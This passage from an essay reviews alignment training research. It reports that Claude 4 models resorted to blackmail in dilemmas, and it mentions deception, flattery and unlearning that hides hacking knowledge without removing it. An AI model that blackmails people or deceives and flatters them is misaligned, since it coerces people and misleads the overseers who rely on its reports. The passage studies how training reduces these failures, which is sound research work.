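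Other training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of why models resorted to blackmail is the kind that Lillicrap and Kording recommend. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so in a dilemma where it could act on its own, the model probably fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about AI. They concluded this by changing the training data and comparing the results, without tracing the behaviour to particular weights.

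They could do this because they could restart from identical copies of a model and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with children. Such experiments support Belrose's claim that developers have much better tools than parents. But developers had to find by trial and error which data worked, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of it did. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

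*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that good training can carry over to new situations. AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Marks worries about evaluators being fooled in cases where no reliable test exists.

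Lindsey is less encouraging about training in general, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between the many kinds of training they compared. But poor generalization does count against the idea that being able to change every weight makes the result reliable. A developer can choose the change that most improves a score, but the score covers only the situations someone thought to include.

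Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous information about hacking. The models did worse on questions about hacking after the training, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Shone and Dunlap learned this partly by comparing individual units before and after the training, which they could do only because they had both sets of weights. Someone who looked only at the test scores might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.
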